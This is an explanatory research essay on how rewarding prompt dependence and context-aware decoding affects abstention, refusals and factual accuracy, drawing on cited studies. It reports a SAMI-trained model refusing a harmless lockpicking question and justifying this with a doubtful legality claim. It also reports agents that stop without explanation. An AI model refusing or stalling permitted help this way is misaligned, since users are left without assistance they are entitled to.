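Early chatbot experiments are the closest thing to a test of whether rewarding specificity reduces evasion. But those chatbots had no true age or name to give, so the experiments measured blandness more than evasion. The judges' ratings for DialoGPT and MIPO don't measure how often a model withheld an answer it had.

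*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, and separates holding back for a stated reason from merely doing nothing. In 17.8% of the runs that called for holding back, the agent took no critical action and gave no explanation. The benchmark counts these runs as failures because stopping without explanation leaves the user with nothing to act on. Counting them as successes would raise one model, Kimi K2.5, by 24.1 points on the combined score for acting and abstaining correctly.

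### Scoring an admission of ignorance

Most tests give no credit for abstaining. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes the same problem in agent benchmarks. In one database test, an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that checks first.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists several exceptions. The evaluations AA-Omniscience and FACTS account for abstention, and training methods such as TruthRL give separate rewards for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. These methods target the choice in the library example directly, without using PMI.

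Another proposal, from Kalai and colleagues, is to state the scoring rule in the prompt. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested this on 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With t at 0.75, all 12 scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

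Adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold t from 0.5 to 0.9 barely changed the rate (−0.8 points), so the wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. Poor estimates of their own accuracy don't fully explain this, because the models also barely responded to the threshold when Moon gave them the probability that an answer was correct.

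The added line also gives "I abstain" a high PMI whatever the question, because the line contains that reply and so makes it far more likely than it would be after an empty prompt. The high score would therefore reflect the instruction rather than the model's doubt about this question. If the baseline were instead the same instruction followed by other questions, the PMI would be close to zero, since the models abstained on nearly all of them.

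### Refusals and CARP's safety losses

A standard refusal can have high PMI if the model rarely gives it to other prompts. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmful, and a model writes "I can't help with that" after 90% of those and 1% of the rest. The refusal's overall probability is 0.0189, and its PMI after a harmful prompt is 3.86. If the model refused 30% of harmless prompts instead, the PMI would drop to 1.08. If the baseline contained only harmful prompts, as it might in safety training data, the PMI would be zero.

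A harmful answer can score even higher. If the model gives harmful instructions with a probability of 0.001 after the request, and one in ten million over all prompts, those instructions have a PMI of 9.21. A specificity reward would discourage necessary refusals as well as needless ones.

CARP's results show a conflict between rewarding specificity and rewarding safe refusals. The method lowers a reward model's score for a response when a decoder can't easily recover the prompt from it. Lu and colleagues note that a safe refusal can look off-topic beside a dangerous answer that does what the user asked. They therefore switch the signal off for pairs in which the preferred response has a much higher recovery error than the rejected one.

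Even with this safeguard, accuracy on RewardBench's safety questions fell from 83.24% to 79.05% for the 2-billion-parameter model and from 89.73% to 88.24% for the 9-billion-parameter one. The table shows the smaller model's accuracy in percent as the weight k on the signal increases.

| k | Safety | Difficult conversations | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 83.24 | 54.82 | 66.18 |
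| 4,000 | 81.62 | 54.82 | 65.41 |
| 16,000 | 79.73 | 58.11 | 68.83 |
| 32,000 | 79.05 | 58.99 | 71.56 |
| 64,000 | 77.43 | 62.72 | 72.47 |

Safety accuracy fell at every step, while the other two categories mostly improved. This steady decline is better evidence of a real trade-off than the single comparison at k = 32,000. The larger model's safety accuracy stayed between 89.3% and 89.6% until k reached 64,000, so the trade-off may be smaller for stronger models.

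When Lu and colleagues set the safeguard's cutoff so high that it would almost never apply, the smaller model's safety accuracy fell to 65.68%. Accuracy also fell in the other categories, and the overall result was worse than with ordinary training. The excluded pairs must therefore include more than refusals.

RRM, which trains reward models to reject responses written for other prompts, lost even more safety accuracy in the same experiments, scoring 68.92% with the smaller model and 80.95% with the larger. One likely reason is that RRM labels a refusal written for one harmful request as the losing response to another, even though it suits both. Lu and colleagues also had to adapt RRM's handling of ties, which may have contributed.

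RewardBench's safety category includes harmless questions that sound dangerous, where the better response answers instead of refusing. Lu and colleagues report one figure for the whole category, so it isn't clear whether CARP made the reward model score harmful answers too highly, made it worse at recognising harmless questions, or both.

Developers usually reduce needless refusals by training and testing models on both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. They reward the appropriate response to each, which may be a full answer, a partial one or a refusal with a reason. The appropriate response depends on whether the request is harmful, which PMI doesn't measure.

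### When the principles are part of the prompt

A reward for depending on the prompt can also produce refusals. Asked "How do I pick a lock?", the base Mistral 7B model listed tools and steps. After three rounds of SAMI, which trains a model to make its responses depend on written principles, the model declined and recommended a locksmith. The prompt included principles of helpfulness and harmlessness.

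The effect on refusals depends on which text the reward treats as the prompt. Suppose the model refuses a question 80% of the time when the principles call for harmlessness and 10% of the time when they call for the opposite. If both sets of principles are equally common, the refusal has an average probability of 45% and a conditional PMI of 0.58 under the harmless set. The same refusal might do badly under CARP, because CARP's decoder has to recover the user's request from it.

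Fränken and colleagues give this refusal as an example, not as a measured rate. It isn't clearly an improvement. The trained model justified refusing by saying that picking locks is "illegal in most jurisdictions", which is doubtful, since people may generally pick their own locks. A user locked out of a shed would also get less help than before.

### When the answer is in a document

The case for rewarding dependence on the prompt is much stronger when the prompt contains the facts. Suppose the user supplies a local history that says the library opened in 1907. The probability of "In 1907" rises from 0.02 to 0.90, the probability of "I don't know" falls from 0.40 to 0.05, and the other 29 years share the remaining 0.05. With the question held fixed, the conditional PMI between the document and the reply is 3.81 for 1907, −2.45 for each other year and −2.08 for the abstention.

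The question alone shows that the answer is a year, but not which year. The document gives the year, so subtracting the prediction made without the document leaves the information that separates the true year from false ones. When a model answers from memory, that information would have to come from its weights, which produce both of the predictions being compared.

van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, applied the idea to one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. They suspected that a model unsure of what comes next falls back on words that are common in general, whether or not the article supports them. In 500 summaries that people had checked word by word, the model's entropy was indeed higher where an unsupported passage began than at supported words, at 3.12 against 2.39 for BART, the stronger of their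 two models.

The method applies the first MMI formula to each token, but penalises common words only when the model is uncertain, meaning that the entropy exceeds a threshold. Applying the penalty to every token lowered ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a human summary, by 3.13%, while applying it only when the model was uncertain lowered ROUGE-L by 0.977%. Part of that loss may be harmless, because the human summaries often contain facts that aren't in the article.

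The evidence for better factual accuracy is weak. For the weaker model, one automatic measure rose from 0.155 to 0.167 and another fell from 0.221 to 0.193. van der Poel and colleagues trust the first more because its classifier was trained on the same kind of summary. For BART, both measures barely changed. A follow-up, *Mitigating Hallucination in Abstractive Summarization with Domain-Conditional Mutual Information* (2024), makes the mutual information conditional on the text's domain.

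*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports much larger gains from context-aware decoding (CAD), a form of classifier-free guidance in which the comparison prompt omits only the document. The paper uses a strength of γ = 1.5 for summaries and γ = 2 for questions where the document contradicts the model's memory. In its opening example, a document lists Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022, but without CAD, LLaMA still answers that the country has won two.

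The table gives results in percent for the larger LLaMA model tested and for FLAN-T5, which had further training in following instructions. An automatic classifier scored the factual accuracy of the summaries.

| Test | LLaMA 30B | With CAD | FLAN-T5 11B | With CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | 76.8 | 87.8 | 90.4 | 93.1 |
| Summaries of BBC articles | 47.7 | 66.4 | 29.8 | 35.0 |
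| Questions with the original document | 23.8 | 34.0 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| Questions with an altered document | 9.6 | 37.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |

In one example of the errors CAD can remove, ordinary sampling produced a summary that gave an Irish actor's age at death ("aged 82") and wrongly called him a Westminster actor. The summary produced with CAD left out the age and named two television series from the article.

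Shi and colleagues sampled the summaries both with and without CAD, so some of the gain on summaries may come from guidance sharpening the sampling. This can't explain the gains on questions, where they used greedy decoding. FLAN-T5 gained less than LLaMA on every test and lost accuracy with the original documents, although its training had already included that set of questions.

### Why CAD can reject an answer the model knows

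In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) tested CAD on newer models. They paired each question with a short passage that either stated the correct answer or mentioned a plausible wrong one, such as a nearby year. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o mini graded as correct.

| Model | Correct passage, ordinary decoding | Correct passage, CAD | Misleading passage, ordinary decoding | Misleading passage, CAD |
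|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6 | 75.6 | 51.3 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.8 | 67.6 | 57.8 | 29.8 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 87.9 | 79.0 | 52.8 | 41.0 |

CAD did worse in every case, even when the passage stated the answer. Whether misleading passages do harm by themselves depends on the grading method. Under exact matching, the smaller Llama model scored 60.4% without the passage, 36.2% with it and 11.4% with CAD. When GPT-4o mini graded the answers, the scores were 40.8%, 51.3% and 32.5%.

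One of their examples suggests why CAD can give a wrong answer even when the passage is correct. The question asks who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and the passage names Michael Gambon. Ordinary decoding answers "Michael Gambon", but CAD answers "Richard Harris", the actor who died. Suppose the passage lowers Gambon's probability from 0.90 to 0.85 and raises Harris's from 0.01 to 0.12, because it mentions the first actor. At γ = 2, Gambon's weight is 0.85²/0.90 = 0.80 and Harris's is 0.12²/0.01 = 1.44. The right answer was already very probable without the passage, so the passage could add little to it. A reward for dependence on the document then favours other answers that the document makes more likely.

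CAD worked better for summaries. It raised an automatic measure of whether the source supports a dialogue summary from 74.8 to 77.4 for the smaller Llama model and from 78.8 to 81.0 for the larger, but lowered it from 68.9 to 64.6 for Ministral. A model's training data usually won't include the contents of a private conversation, so the problem in the Dumbledore example should arise less often here.

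*CoCoA* (2025) responds to CAD's fixed strength by adapting the contrast to the model's confidence. Tao and Agrawal's method instead ignores the passage when it barely changes a confident prediction, and uses the ordinary prediction with the passage when that prediction is clear. It falls back on a contrast for only 1% to 2% of tokens, and removing the contrast hardly changed the results in a small test. With misleading passages, the method scored much higher than ordinary decoding on the smaller Llama model by exact matching, but only 52.2% to 51.3% when GPT-4o mini graded the answers.

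### When the document is wrong

If the local history gave 1911 by mistake, "In 1911" would get the conditional PMI of 3.81. Shi and colleagues deliberately put this kind of error in their altered documents. They replaced the correct name in each document with a random one and counted the random name as the right answer. The rise from 9.6% to 37.7% therefore measures how much more often the model follows the document, which is useful for questions about a contract or a novel but dangerous for questions about the world.

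*When Context Misleads* (Jin, Yang and Chen, 2026) used the same kind of altered document and counted the true answer as correct. Qwen2.5 14B answered 91.5% of the questions correctly from memory, but only 42.0% with the misleading document, even when instructed to be sceptical. Across five models and three sets of misleading documents, 57.9% of answers repeated the document's error and 25.8% were correct. The paper didn't test CAD, but CAD amplifies the document's influence, so it would presumably make models repeat the error more often.

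Their own method lets the contrast work in either direction. It gives each token a probability proportional to

p(t | user's prompt) × [ p(t | document) / p(t | memory) ]^λ,

where the last two predictions come from instructions to follow the document and to ignore it. A positive λ moves the answer toward the document and a negative one toward memory. Correct answers rose to 58.3% and repeated errors fell to 22.5%. On questions with accurate documents, accuracy fell by 0.6 to 7.2 points.

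The sign of λ depends partly on the model's confidence in each source and partly on the user's instructions. The instructions matter because the two predictions show that the sources disagree, but not which one the user wants. Jin and colleagues set the initial trust in the document to 0.9 if the user asks for answers strictly from the text, and to 0.3 if the user asks for the truth. Without this initial preference, Qwen2.5 14B's accuracy with misleading documents fell from 73.7% to 63.1%.

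*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an earlier finding that six models abandoned answers they knew in over 60% of cases when an unrelated passage came first. *Task Matters* (2025) found that adding explanations to passages that contradict a model's knowledge made the model rely more on those passages. This improved performance on tasks that required following the passage but reduced it on tasks that required the model's own knowledge.

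### When neither the document nor memory has the answer

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *When to Speak, When to Abstain*, built a test that includes questions the model can't answer from either its own knowledge or the passage it is given. They checked what each model knew by sampling its answers repeatedly, then paired each question with a relevant passage and an irrelevant one. The table gives results for Llama 3 8B on one set of questions. The F1 score, out of 100, combines how often the model abstains or answers when it should with how often it is right to do so.

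| Method | F1 for abstaining | F1 for answering |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding with the passage | 2.18 | 57.26 |
| CAD | 2.14 | 55.34 |
| An instruction to abstain if unsure | 52.05 | 60.22 |
| Contrastive decoding with abstention | 55.49 | 72.06 |

CAD had no real effect on abstention, because the model almost never abstained in the first place. Telling it that it could abstain produced most of the improvement, as in Moon's experiments. Kim and colleagues' own method blends three predictions: one from memory, one from the passage and one from a prompt that includes the instruction about abstaining. The third gets more weight when the first two are both uncertain. This improved abstention by only about three points over the instruction alone. Its main benefit was fewer mistakes on questions the model could answer.

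Rewarding only supported statements can cause the opposite problem. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) describes training small reasoning models with a reward for each sentence that agrees with the supplied text. The models learned to write correct sentences that added no information, so the training also penalised sentences that repeated an earlier one too closely. Because this penalty compares sentences within a single response, it doesn't favour an invented date over an honest "I don't know" just because the date is rarer.
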